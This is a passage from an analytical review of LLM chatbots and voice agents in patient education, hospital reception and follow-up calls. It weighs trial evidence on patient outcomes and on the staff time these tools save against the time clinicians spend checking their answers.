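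Another method is to train the model on local material. *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (Huang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes OPBot, a chatbot at a hospital in Zhanjiang, southern China. The team trained it on texts from the International Osteoporosis Foundation, which nurses adapted for Chinese patients, and on 128 records of past consultations (361 before the team removed duplicates and irrelevant entries). Two clinical staff judged 86.7% of the chatbot's answers suitable. Because the rest were not, the team recommends that staff review its answers every day.

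An agent with access to a patient's record can explain that patient's cancer instead of cancer in general. MedEduChat calls functions that fetch the diagnosis, treatments, laboratory results and clinical notes. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the software deletes the oldest material first, so it can lose a relevant note from years ago. MedEduChat's explanations also omit anything missing from the record and can repeat its errors. One of the clinicians who reviewed the answers warned of manual errors and confusing abbreviations in patients' files.

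Some developers restrict the agent to less information. *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal* (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that the University of California, San Diego, tested for explaining test results inside the patient portal. Its prompt requires answers "based solely on the test results provided" at a sixth-grade reading level, and forbids the model to invent results. An assistant that strictly used only the test results could tell Maria that her potassium of 5.4 is above the laboratory's range, but it could not connect this with her lisinopril.

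The developer also has to decide which questions the agent should refuse. OPBot answers every question about medication or treatment with "Please consult your doctor." That is a safe reply to Maria's question about stopping her tablets, but she would then write to the clinic, and the nurse would still have to answer her. MedEduChat declines questions that research has not settled and suggests asking a health care provider.

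Neither reply passes the question to anyone, so refused questions need another way to reach staff. At Zhanjiang, a specialist nurse and a case manager checked OPBot's conversations once a day for unanswered questions, wrong answers and signs of misunderstanding, so a worrying message could wait up to a day. For future versions, Hao and colleagues propose live auditing, a clinician override and set response times for urgent cases.

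The workload of reviewing an agent's output depends on whether the agent writes documents or holds conversations. *OncoEducate* describes a tool that writes handouts about cancer drug regimens from a locked prompt and a fixed template. A clinician reviews each handout before patients get it. Since the text depends on the diagnosis, the regimen and the aim of treatment, a clinic could check one handout carefully and give it to many patients. Every conversation is different, so each one needs its own review.

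### The Shanghai trial

The largest reported effect on doctors' workload comes from Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center, where Zheng Liu's team studied men about to have their prostate removed for newly diagnosed cancer. Before this operation, the surgical team explains the plan, risks and possible complications, answers questions and has the patient sign the consent form. Patients in the intervention group first asked an LLM system their questions, then had this talk as usual.

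The researchers randomised rooms instead of individual patients, with 138 men in the AI group and 130 in the control group. Roommates therefore could not pass the AI's answers to the other group. But roommates talk to each other and see the same staff, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. If a room holds m patients and the correlation between roommates' scores is ρ, n patients count as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With three patients to a room and a correlation of 0.1, for example, the 268 men would count as about 223. The reported differences are probably large enough to survive this correction.

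The team presented the trial at two American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) conferences, in February and at the end of May 2026. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* covers the first, and a conference review by Joshua (2026), an Australian oncologist, covers the second. Anxiety is the median score on the GAD-7, a seven-question scale from 0 to 21, and workload is the surgeons' NASA-TLX score, from 0 to 100.

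| | February: AI group | February: control | May–June: AI group | May–June: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' anxiety | 3.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| Surgeons' workload | 37 | 54 | 37 | 54 |
| Length of the talk | 10.8 minutes | 19.4 minutes | 12.6 minutes | 21.9 minutes |

Both reports give the same patient numbers and workload scores, but they differ on the times and the control group's anxiety score, and neither explains why. In both, the talk was around nine minutes shorter per patient, a reduction of more than 40%.

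That figure almost certainly leaves out the time staff spent checking the AI's answers. According to the trial's registry entry, reproduced in Tundra Space's *AI-LLM Communication Aid in Prostate Cancer Care (AI-CAP)*, the researchers planned to verify every answer before a patient saw it. MedPath's copy of the entry, under the same title, does not list the time this took among the outcomes. The surgeons filled in the NASA-TLX an hour after their talk with the patient, so it covers the talk, not the checking. The ASCO Post reports that the team hopes to reduce "manual review" in future by sending unsuitable questions straight to physicians, which implies that people did a good deal of it.

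Patients asked about 13 questions each, so checking the answers would use up the 8.6 minutes saved per patient in February if it took roughly 39 seconds per answer. The later figures give 43 seconds. A quick reader could check a short answer about catheter care in less time than that, but an answer about a particular patient's risk of incontinence would take longer. If junior staff did the checking, the hospital might still gain, because their time costs less than surgeons' time. The trial measured only surgeons' time.

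The fall in anxiety is also hard to interpret. The AI group had an extra conversation about their worries and the control group had nothing in its place, so a leaflet or half an hour with a nurse might have helped as much. Patients knew whether they had used the system. The main registered outcome was the change in anxiety from before the talk, but The ASCO Post and Joshua give only the scores after it. The trial also excluded men with a history of diagnosed depression, anxiety disorder or insomnia, who might need the most support.

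In an exploratory analysis, patients were less anxious after the AI conversation, before they had spoken to a surgeon. According to the registry entry, this analysis was planned to compare the AI group with its own earlier scores, so it cannot separate the system's effect from patients calming down on their own.

It is harder to know what patients understood when they signed. The registered outcomes cover anxiety, mood, coping, satisfaction, quality of life and blood pressure. In one questionnaire, patients rate how well they feel they understand their illness, but no outcome measures whether they know the operation's risks. The talk was nine minutes shorter, and it may have left out only explanations that patients had already read, or something they needed.

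Joshua welcomes the result and thinks such a system could support nurse-led education in Australia. He would want local validation, translation, privacy safeguards, legal oversight and a route for escalating distressed patients, all of which take staff time.

### The osteoporosis trial

Between February and September 2024, Huang and colleagues randomised 100 hospital patients with osteoporosis to the chatbot OPBot or to ordinary teaching by a nurse with a printed handbook. Among the 88 patients analysed, nurses spent a median of 5 minutes per patient in the chatbot group and 23 minutes in the control group. The researchers measured this time directly, but the nurses recorded it themselves and knew which patients had the chatbot.

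Teaching time varied widely around the average with the chatbot. The middle half of patients needed 20 to 25 minutes of a nurse's time with ordinary teaching and 2 to 17 minutes with the chatbot, so at least a quarter of the chatbot patients needed nearly as much time as those taught the ordinary way.

The recorded time covers teaching, consultation and help with using the chatbot, but the daily check of OPBot's conversations by the specialist nurse and the case manager is not listed. If 50 patients used the chatbot for about five days each over some seven months, the ward had roughly one user at a time. The 18 minutes saved come to 3.6 minutes a day over five days, so the saving would disappear if the two checkers each spent just under two minutes a day. They may well have spent less, because patients asked OPBot only 85 questions in the whole trial, fewer than two each. With twenty users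 at once, staff would also spend less time per patient opening the system.

The small number of questions also suggests that OPBot saved time mainly by replacing the bedside lesson with reading material and a quiz, and only a little by answering questions. A good website might have saved much of the same time. The specialist nurse and the case manager rated 76 of the 85 answers highly reliable and one unreliable, and the chatbot could not answer six questions.

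Patients in the group given the OPBot chatbot scored 80 on a knowledge test before discharge, against 75 in the control group, from similar starting scores of 55 and 53. Huang and colleagues caution that the chatbot's built-in quiz resembled the test, so its users may simply have recognised the questions. Nurses then telephoned patients one, three and six months after discharge. Use of calcium supplements was better sustained in the chatbot group, although that group appeared to start from a lower level. The groups did not differ significantly in exercise, time in the sun or total score. The trial did not measure bone density or fractures.

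Only 100 of the 643 patients the team screened met the criteria and volunteered. The trial excluded anyone unable or unwilling to use a smartphone, and the participants' average age was about 70. If the same share of a ward's patients used the chatbot in ordinary practice, the 18 minutes would fall to an average of under three across the whole ward. Uptake would probably be higher outside a trial because patients wouldn't have to sign a consent form, but nurses would still have to teach those who didn't use the chatbot.

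### What nurses said after six months

Tang and colleagues interviewed nurses in Tianjin who had worked with an education chatbot for six months in a randomised trial. The nurses introduced patients to the chatbot, explained how to use it and read the conversations afterwards. Several said that patients interrupted them less with repeated questions and that teaching had become more consistent between nurses.

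The nurses also described new work. Some of the chatbot's answers did not fit the patient's situation, so the nurse had to correct them and go back to the patient. One nurse worried about what would happen if they forgot to check. Patients who used the chatbot came with more questions, some of them unexpected, and a junior nurse said she could hardly keep up. The nurses felt their responsibility had grown because they remained accountable for answers they had not written.

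These findings are impressions, and the interviewer had helped coordinate the trial. The chatbot also ran on a small, outdated open model, and a better one would need fewer corrections. But better answers would not necessarily reduce follow-up questions. A patient who understands more about a stem cell transplant has more to ask about, which is good for the patient but adds to the nurse's workload.

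### Confidence and usability

Fifteen men with prostate cancer used the MedEduChat agent for 20 to 30 minutes while a researcher watched on a shared screen. Their confidence in managing their health rose from 9.9 to 13.9 out of 16 on a four-question scale, and they rated the agent's usability at 83.7 out of 100. All 15 had a university degree, and eight had already spent more than three hours reading about their cancer. The study had no comparison group and did not measure clinicians' time, although the developers wanted to relieve busy clinicians.

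A medical physicist, a radiation oncologist and a specialist in prostate cancer education rated 85 exchanges from the 12 patients who shared their conversations. On a scale from 1 to 3, the answers averaged 2.9 for correctness, 2.7 for safety and 2.3 for personalisation. Personalisation scored lowest even though it was the reason for connecting the agent to the patient record.

Correct answers can still distress patients. One man said that some of MedEduChat's suggestions, such as preventive surgery, could leave him "an emotional wreck", and another found it frightening to read about death. A doctor who sees a patient's face change can stop and ask what is wrong, but MedEduChat received only typed text. The first man also liked that the agent refused to answer some questions, because knowing that a question had no settled answer eased the anxiety of waiting for one.

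In the San Diego study, 131 patients used the assistant in a test copy of the portal in July and August 2025 to ask about their own results. They rated its usability at 81 out of 100, and 77% said they were very or extremely likely to use it again. Most (82%) had a college degree, but those without one were keener to use it again, which is encouraging for a tool meant to help people who struggle with medical language.

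Tai-Seale and colleagues did not test whether patients understood their results better, and the system did not log its answers. One patient, whose pathology report described several colon polyps, asked how worried to be. The researchers comment that the patient would have been better served by knowing which questions to ask, since one polyp was benign but large enough to need continued monitoring. This example suggests that understanding needs its own test, because a patient can feel reassured and rate the tool highly but still miss the next colonoscopy.

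Health services would also want to know whether patients who get an explanation send the clinic fewer messages about their results. Testing this requires a control group in the live portal. Epic, some of whose staff co-authored the study, has since moved to testing the assistant on thousands of simulated conversations with AI-generated patients. A second AI grades these conversations, and people audit them from time to time. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, however, results from simulated patients only weakly predicted those from real ones.

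### Readability

Most research on patient education with LLMs has studied the text instead of the patient. *Improving Large Language Models’ Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes* gives the usual targets. The American Medical Association recommends a sixth-grade reading level, which an average US pupil of 11 or 12 can manage, and the National Institutes of Health recommend seventh to eighth grade. Researchers check a text against these targets with formulas such as the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

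Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Your potassium is a little high" has six words and ten syllables, which gives it a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 6.4. "Your potassium is not high" has five words and eight syllables and scores 5.2. The second sentence is easier to read, but it is wrong for Maria, whose potassium is high. The formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, so it can't detect the error.

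Chatbots do not reliably write at the recommended reading level on their own. In *Evaluating the reliability, quality, and readability of AI-generated patient education*, Koluman, Aloglu Ciftci and colleagues (2026) put 20 common questions about bunions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 at their default settings, and several readability measures were above that level. DeepSeek's answers were the easiest to read, but three surgeons who did not know which model had written each answer rated Gemini's more reliable on the causes and symptoms of bunions (5.50 against 4.55 out of 7).

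Models can make existing texts easier to read, but they sometimes lose content. *ChatGPT as an AI-Enabled Educational Resource in Nursing Practice* cites a study in which ChatGPT lowered medical texts from a grade 11 to a grade 9 reading level and largely kept their content, while Google's Bard reached a lower grade by cutting a substantial part of it. Both models are old. A newer one can probably write at a sixth-grade level on request, but someone still has to compare the simplified version with the original.

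### Discharge papers and consent

Patients leaving hospital get a summary that doctors write mainly for other doctors. An LLM can rewrite it in plain language, and readers seem to understand the rewritten version better. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* reports two experiments, one with 341 adults recruited online and one with 791 medical and nursing students in Turin. The researchers assigned people to a letter by whether their age was odd or even. Median comprehension scores were 4 with the GPT-4 letter against 2 with the traditional one among the online adults, and 4 against 3 among the students. None of the participants was reading about their own illness on the day they went home.

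It is less clear how accurate these explanations are. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 medical experts assessed GPT-4o's versions of 20 cardiology summaries. They agreed that the text was correct in 85% of ratings when the model rewrote the whole summary at once and in 80% when it worked section by section. They agreed that it was harmless in 83% and 88% of ratings, respectively. *Patients Prefer Human Empathy, but Not Always Human Wording*, a trial in emergency eye care, cites a separate study that found potentially harmful problems in a meaningful minority of AI-written discharge instructions. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* reviews 28 studies of patient-friendly radiology reports. The summaries generally scored higher for clarity and patients' confidence, but the amount of correction clinicians had to make varied.

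A plain-language letter adds work at first, because the doctor still writes the medical summary and someone has to check the letter against it. The hospital recovers that time only if patients who understand their instructions call less often, make fewer medication mistakes or avoid coming back. Experiments with volunteers or anonymised summaries cannot detect these effects.

Delegating part of the consent conversation to an LLM looks like a more direct way to save time, because senior surgeons already delegate part of it to junior doctors for that reason. *Is Consent-GPT valid?* examines this proposal. In the UK, the treating surgeon remains responsible when a junior doctor does this, and would presumably want to know what an LLM had told the patient.

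Researchers have so far worked mostly on consent forms. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a review, reports that GPT-4 lowered the median reading level of forms from 15 US medical centres from grade 13.9 to 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, however, reviewers gave lower ratings to the descriptions of risk after an LLM had shortened the sentences. A simpler form does not improve consent if it plays down the chance of liver failure. None of the document studies in the review showed that patients understood more, made better decisions or received safer care.

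Randomised trials are beginning to appear. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* found 33 studies, of which 21 were cross-sectional and only a few randomised. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* mentions a randomised study of consent before joint replacement in which patients who had AI support were less anxious, the same kind of benefit as in Shanghai.

### Support between appointments

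Patients with long-term illnesses manage on their own for most of the year, and an agent could answer questions, ask about symptoms and encourage them to take their medicines. Clinicians would save time if this prevented calls, extra appointments or admissions. *Conversational Agents for Asthma and Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease Management* (Hassan, Teo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of such agents, with or without LLMs, from a search up to February 2025. Most were small pilots, and only four measured clinical outcomes such as asthma control or whether patients took their medication. In one study, four patients tried a voice assistant for a single session. Users often complained about stilted conversation, slow responses and a lack of personal relevance.

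Results from earlier digital tools suggest that expectations for LLM agents should be modest. Hassan and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 17 randomised trials with 2,027 participants, in which digital programmes for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease improved quality of life but had no significant effect on emergency visits or hospital admissions. They also cite an average dropout of about 43% from app-based programmes for chronic disease. LLM agents can hold better conversations than those apps could, which may keep more patients using them, but longer use also produces more conversations for someone to monitor.

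Fudan University has registered another randomised trial, of an LLM agent that supports men with newly diagnosed metastatic prostate cancer through the messaging app WeChat. The summary in Tundra Space's *AI-Assisted Patient Support in mHSPC* lists anxiety, patients' perception of their illness, sleep and satisfaction as outcomes, but not staff time.

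## Reception desks and follow-up phone calls

A nurse at a busy hospital reception desk deals with a new person about every minute, whereas teaching a patient about an illness takes many minutes. An LLM agent therefore saves little time at the desk unless it handles nearly every question without help. Phone calls before and after treatment take longer, and staff often can't complete them because patients don't answer during working hours.

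### The Chinese reception trial

Erping Long, Yulan Nie and their team ran the first large test of an LLM at a reception desk, reported in *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* (2024). Nurses staff these desks in China. The team first recorded 35,418 conversations at ten desks in Wuhan and Shenzhen. The conversations lasted just over a minute on average. In 43% of them, patients wanted practical information, such as where to print an invoice. In another third they asked which department to visit, often because of a symptom, and in 21% they asked a health question, such as what to take for a fever. More than half of the conversations therefore touched on medical matters, although reception usually counts as administrative work.

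The researchers turned the recordings into short notes on where departments are, when clinics open and which papers patients need, and gave these to a chatbot called SSPEC. In a test before the trial, evaluators rated its answers 4.18 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The rating was 1.98 without the notes and 2.74 when the hospital's handbook replaced them. Someone has to update the notes whenever a clinic moves, which adds to the time spent supervising the tool.

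The team then randomised 2,185 patients at a hospital in Shenzhen and analysed 2,164. Of these, 1,084 talked to a nurse as usual. The other 1,080 spoke into a microphone, software transcribed their speech, SSPEC wrote an answer and a synthetic voice read it out. A nurse reviewed and corrected the answer only when an alert marked it as uncertain. The researchers' list of phrases that signal uncertainty includes "I'm not sure", reminders that the program is a language model, and advice to visit the hospital, which doesn't help patients who are already there.

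| Measure | Nurse with SSPEC | Nurse alone |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.39 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 4.37 | 3.42 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 4.14 | 3.27 |
| Factual accuracy (1 to 5) | 4.18 | 4.23, not significant |
| Safety (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 4.00, not significant |
| Conversations with repeated questions and answers | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Conversations with negative emotion | 2.4% | 7.8% |

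The nurses in the control group seem to have worked much as nurses normally do, since 14.3% of the earlier recordings also contained repeated questions. The higher empathy ratings are partly due to longer answers. When a patient asked for the gastroenterology department, a nurse gave its area and floor and scored 2 for empathy. SSPEC gave the same location, wished the patient a nice day, offered more help and scored 4. A patient in a hurry might prefer the nurse's answer.

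Uncertain wording is a weak warning sign because wrong answers can be worded confidently. In their review, *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) note that the alert missed 6 of the 40 answers researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. If answers were missed as often at a desk that sees a patient every minute for eight hours, there would be two or three missed answers a day. In one example from the trial's supplement, a parent reported that a child was wheezing and suddenly having trouble breathing. The nurse sent them straight to the emergency department. SSPEC directed them to paediatrics on the third floor and mentioned the emergency department only at the end. Evaluators gave the nurse 5 for safety and the chatbot 1. A newer model would probably put the emergency department first.

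The trial's figures work out to about 36 alerts, so nurses had to step in for roughly one patient in 30. Long told Yale Scientific, in *Introducing Your New Receptionist*, that the chatbot could completely handle 95% of responses. That could free a lot of nursing time, but only if one nurse can supervise several chatbots, which the trial did not test. The researchers asked nurses whether SSPEC had reduced their workload (yes, no or unsure) but, as El Arab and colleagues point out, measured neither response time nor net nursing workload. The protocol also limited the trial to patients aged 20 to 60, which excludes many of the people who use hospitals most.

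There seems to have been no second randomised trial at a reception desk. El Arab and colleagues searched five databases up to September 2026 and found 28 reports on agents and similar systems in or near nursing. Only four tested a system with patients in real care, and of these only the Shenzhen trial was about reception.

Health systems have begun to use agents on their phone lines. At WellSpan Health, which serves parts of Pennsylvania and Maryland, a voice agent manages more than half of the primary care appointments that patients book by phone, according to *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin et al., 2026). The paper comes from Hippocratic AI, the US company that makes the agent. Callers mention a symptom in 2.74% of the company's scheduling calls. One woman who rang to book described several falls, a blow to the head and a painful hip, and the agent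 transferred her to a member of staff.

Booking agents can also tell a caller that they have an appointment when they don't. In the company's audits, this happened in 0.49% of scheduling interactions, falling to 0.13% after the company added software that checks each booking against the calendar during the call. The company says a second check after the call finds the remaining cases within minutes. Staff then have to call those patients back.

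### How a voice agent handles a call

Older automated calls read out a script and ask the patient to press a key. *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine* (Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar, 2025) describes the newer kind as LLM-based systems that understand and produce natural speech in real time. One example is Hippocratic AI's Polaris, which might call Maria a week after her potassium result to ask how she feels and collect a blood pressure reading.

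The first step is speech recognition, which turns Maria's words into text. On the company's medical recordings, Polaris makes about 8 errors per 100 words, half as many as the commercial system it was compared with. Short answers are risky because each word carries so much meaning, and "no" can be transcribed as "now" or "five" as "fine". When the software detects a single word, a second model uses the conversation to choose among similar-sounding alternatives, which cut errors on such words from 2.4% to 0.2%. The same error rates appear on Hippocratic AI's *Introducing Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture*, a page about the previous version, so they do not show that the newer version recognizes speech more accurately.

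Speech recognition is worse in some languages. General Arabic systems often get more than 30% of medicine names wrong, and a Spanish "sí" can be transcribed as the letter C. If the software transcribes Maria's 150 as 115, every later step will use the wrong number. Polaris therefore reads important details back to the patient and saves them only after the patient confirms. This makes the call longer and relies on the patient listening.

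The conversation model then writes the reply. Long silences make people interrupt or lose patience, so Hippocratic AI aims for the agent to start speaking within about a second. Speech recognition and voice generation take up to half of that, leaving the model roughly half a second to begin. The strongest models often take several seconds to start replying, so the company uses a faster model made by removing layers from Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. A call after a hospital stay can exceed 60 turns, and a single model tends to lose track of details in a call that long.

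More than thirty supervising models monitor the conversation, each with a narrow job, such as detecting an overdose, checking the caller's identity or recognising when someone needs to speak to a human. Some guide the reply before the patient hears it, while slower ones pause the agent before a sensitive step. In the company's audits of live calls, the conversation model alone made errors in 3.1% of medication tasks and 7.4% of escalation decisions, compared with 0.01% and 0.07% with the supervising models. The supervising models catch reasoning errors much better than speech recognition errors, because they mostly work from the same transcript as the conversation model.

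Polaris escalates a call either by transferring it immediately or by having staff review it within 24 hours. The share of connected calls it escalated fell from 3.4% in June 2025 to 0.77% in August. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the fall to fewer unnecessary escalations, which would save staff time. The rate could also have fallen because the kinds of calls changed, or because Polaris missed some cases and nobody noticed.

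### Recording the answers

In the last step, the agent fills in a form or writes a note for the record. Patients may answer questions before the agent asks them, change their minds or wander off the subject. Polaris fills in the form during the call, goes through the whole transcript afterwards and then resolves any conflicts between the two versions. Human reviewers checked a random 2.5% of calls in late 2025 and corrected 0.12% to 0.17% of the fields. About one call in 200 contained at least one mistake.

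Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* that an LLM without such controls does much worse on long forms. They collected 32 follow-up forms from medical projects, with 10 to 146 questions each. More than half had branches, so that, for example, a patient who has given up smoking gets extra questions about quitting. The researchers tested two designs on three of the forms.

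In the end-to-end design, an LLM (Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-Chat or GPT-4.1) received the whole form, the conversation so far and instructions, and handled every step itself. In the structured design, ordinary code decided which questions came next, and an LLM (Qwen-Plus) worded them and picked out the answers from the patient's replies. The code also repeated any question the patient had not answered.

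All three end-to-end models handled a ten-question form well. With 45 questions, GPT-4.1 never finished within the limit of 80 turns. On the longest form, with 53 questions and branches, Qwen-Plus ended the conversation too early 20 times, GPT-4.1 did so 5 times and DeepSeek-Chat 3 times. All three also repeated questions, skipped some and took wrong branches. Ending early is particularly bad in follow-up, because the agent may not have reached the questions about warning signs.

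The structured system kept its accuracy on the long forms. It needed 46.73% fewer turns on average, mainly because it combined related questions, and it processed 80% to 87.5% less text per turn. But Liu and colleagues tested both designs only in written conversations with three simulated patients. The structured system also looked up example answers that the same patients had produced earlier, so it was not tested on unfamiliar patients. A real patient on the phone may answer only the first part of a combined question. Newer models probably handle long forms better, but fixed code is still a simple way to guarantee that the agent asks every question.

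### The 99.9% safety score

Hippocratic AI reports that Polaris has made more than 10 million patient calls and has a clinical safety score of 99.9%, which is the share of calls with correct advice. Graders found that the incorrect advice in the remaining 0.1% would do no harm.

The company applies the score to "all connected calls", but clinicians cannot have graded 10 million of them. Most of the grading it describes took place in test calls, in which licensed US clinicians called the agent and acted as patients. More than 7,000 clinicians have made over 500,000 such calls across all versions of Polaris. Mukherjee and colleagues describe an earlier round in which 6,294 nurses and 233 physicians made 306,965 calls and flagged anything that seemed unsafe. The company's own nurses then decided whether each concern was valid and how serious it was, and physicians decided complex cases.

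This procedure probably misses some errors, because if the caller didn't notice a mistake, nobody reviewed it and the call counted as correct. The harm categories also describe what a grader thought the advice could cause, since nobody was ill in a test call. A nurse playing a patient gives clear answers and knows which symptoms matter, while the real users in the trial by Bean and colleagues often left out the important ones.

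The company paid the clinicians who made the calls, and no outside group appears to have regraded those calls or audited the live ones. The company's 2026 paper gives the first version of Polaris a score of 93.23%, but its earlier page gives 96.79%. The paper also puts human clinicians at 81.16%, which would mean that they give incorrect advice in nearly one call in five. The table does not show how many clinicians or calls that figure covers.

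If the 0.1% error rate applied to each call, 10 million calls would include 10,000 with incorrect advice. Most of these errors concern the decision to hand a patient over. The company puts their rate at 0.07%, or 7,000 calls, and the graders rated all of them as harmless. The graders found no severe errors, but if they graded 100,000 calls with the current version (the company gives only the total for all versions), the rule of three would still allow up to 300 in 10 million. Calls with real patients would probably contain more errors than calls with clinicians playing patients, so this limit could be too low.

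Escalations also create work for staff at this scale. Ten million connected calls would send 77,000 patients to a person at the August 2025 escalation rate, and 340,000 at the June rate.

### Calls before a heart procedure

The most detailed study of calls from a health system rather than a vendor comes from Mount Sinai in New York. Nurses there used to ring every patient the day before a cardiac catheterisation, in which doctors thread a thin tube into the heart or its arteries. They explained fasting and arrival times, asked about medicines and allergies, and wrote a note. Kini and colleagues gave most of this to a voice agent called Sofiya, which made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients over six months. *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls* reports the results for the two phases of the study:

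| | First 90 days, with constant changes | Next 90 days, routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 806 | 800 |
| Completed | 86.4% | 87.9% |
| No callback from a nurse needed | 36.6% | 42.6% |
| Problems with the AI's reliability | 6.0% | 3.0% |

In about a third of the calls, a nurse had to call back to clarify an answer, check a medicine or deal with a question. Sofiya was not allowed to give advice about medicines. UC San Diego Health's voice agent, described in *First-of-its-Kind AI Voice Tool Redefines GI Procedure Prep*, calls patients before a colonoscopy and includes medication guidance in its instructions. That would prevent more callbacks but brings the agent closer to giving treatment advice.

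In the first phase, six calls ended early because Sofiya gave an unsupported or wrong answer, such as incorrect information about an overnight stay or a wrong callback number. Nurses reviewed every call before the report entered the EHR, so they found and corrected these errors. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai's latest AI assistant*, the project's lead praised the agent for making 15 or 16 calls at the same time, but a nurse still has to review each one.

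The nurses' part took an average of 8.9 minutes per patient, compared with an estimated 20 minutes before. El Arab and colleagues explain that this comparison does not directly measure the time saved. The team calculated the 8.9 minutes from the gaps between signed reports, leaving out gaps of 40 minutes or more. The 20 minutes came from nurses' own estimates, and no patients received ordinary calls during the same months. If the old calls actually took 12 minutes, the saving would be about 3 minutes instead of 11.

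Kini and colleagues calculate a yearly saving of 37.3 twelve-hour shifts, or between eight and nine hours a week, which is plausible for a single unit. The estimate excludes the work of improving the agent during the first three months, when the weekly share of completed calls rose from 58.3% to 92%. The study included only patients who spoke English and could manage the call without an interpreter or relative. *Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls* notes that only patients who finished the call rated it, which helps explain the satisfaction score of 98.1%.

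Patients who need an interpreter take more staff time, so agents may be most helpful with these patients. *Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* describes focus groups in the UK about LLM calls after eye surgery. Trust and privacy were central concerns, as in earlier research on automated calls. Focus groups cannot show how well such an agent understands Turkish over the phone.

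### Blood pressure, screening and test results

Completion varies widely between programmes, and they do not all count it in the same way:

| Purpose of the calls | Called | Reached | Completed the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions before catheterisation, Mount Sinai, routine use | 800 calls | Not separate | 87.9% |
| Blood pressure readings, Emory Healthcare | 2,000 patients | 85% | 57% |
| Normal mammogram results, WellSpan | 11,000 patients | 45.6% | 24.9% |
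| Colonoscopy preparation, WellSpan | 1,627 patients who had opted in | Not given | 30.8% |
| Heart disease follow-up, randomised trial | 5,498 call attempts | 49.5% | Not given |

The reason for the call probably explains part of the difference, since a patient who is due in hospital the next day wants to answer. Emory also kept trying to reach patients for ten weeks.

In the Emory study, voice agents asked older adults with high blood pressure for a recent reading or had them take one during the call. HealthDay's *Voice-Based AI Enables Collection of BP Measurements at Home* reports that a clinician reviewed the readings before they were submitted. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care*, 60% of the patients reached gave a reading that met the requirements, and the health system's rating for blood pressure control rose from one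 star to four. The rating depends on recorded readings, so it can rise when more patients have one on file, even if their health doesn't change. The study had no control group, and one of the researchers works for Guidehealth, a health care company.

Hippocratic AI's figures on screening also lack a comparison with calls from staff. In its outreach for a home test for bowel cancer, 18.2% of Spanish speakers agreed to take the test, against 7.1% of English speakers. This is encouraging because Spanish speakers in the US have had lower screening rates. But some people who agreed to the test may not have returned it, and the groups may have differed in the share already up to date with screening.

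For the mammogram calls, the company reports more than 350 hours of conversation with patients. This saved staff time only if staff would otherwise have made the calls, and many clinics send a letter when a result is normal. Multiplying the 5,019 patients reached by the average of 3.3 minutes gives only about 276 hours, though some patients may have had several calls.

### Randomised trials of follow-up

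The best controlled evidence on follow-up comes from *Artificial intelligence–enhanced management system for secondary prevention of coronary heart disease* (2026), a randomised trial with roughly 540 patients in each group. In the AI group, 86.4% of patients came to an outpatient follow-up visit, compared with 72.6% in the control group. Rates of adverse clinical events were similar (2.6% and 2.2%, respectively), but the events were too rare for the trial to rule out a moderate difference.

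The system combined automated calls with questionnaires and other support, so we can't tell from the trial what the calls contributed. Half of the call attempts failed to connect. The system automatically collected 75.4% of 24,601 data entries, but not the remaining 6,000 or so. More follow-up visits probably benefit patients with heart disease, but they also give clinicians more work.

Trials of calls after a hospital stay are still small or unfinished. *Conversational AI Phone Calls to Support Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (Trivedi, Laranjo and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of automated calls to people with an irregular heartbeat who had recently left hospital. The trial mainly tested whether the calls were feasible, and it had four patients in the call group for each one in the control group, which makes differences between the groups hard to detect. *Nurse-Led Large Language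 Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (Salini, Ajee and colleagues, 2026) is a plan for a randomised trial of an LLM chatbot after heart bypass surgery.

Hospitals also need to know whether follow-up calls help patients. *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization* (2026) tested calls made by nurses 48 hours after discharge at 12 Canadian hospitals, with emergency visits within 30 days as the main outcome. Studies of voice agents rarely measure such outcomes and usually report only completed calls and satisfaction. If a nurse's call does not keep patients out of the emergency department, a hospital could save as much nursing time by dropping the call as by automating it.

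## What checking by clinicians costs and how much it catches

At Mount Sinai, a nurse reviewed every call Sofiya made before the report entered the record, and hospitals that use drafted replies rely on clinicians to correct them. This checking uses up part of the time the tools save. In the earlier example of a nurse who answers 40 messages a day, each draft saved 90 seconds of typing, while correcting it, supervising the tool and answering follow-up questions took 30 seconds. The tool therefore saved time only if the nurse checked each draft in under 60 seconds. Reading a draft addressed to Maria takes perhaps 15 seconds, but comparing it with her potassium results, medication list and the plan from her last visit could easily take more than a minute.

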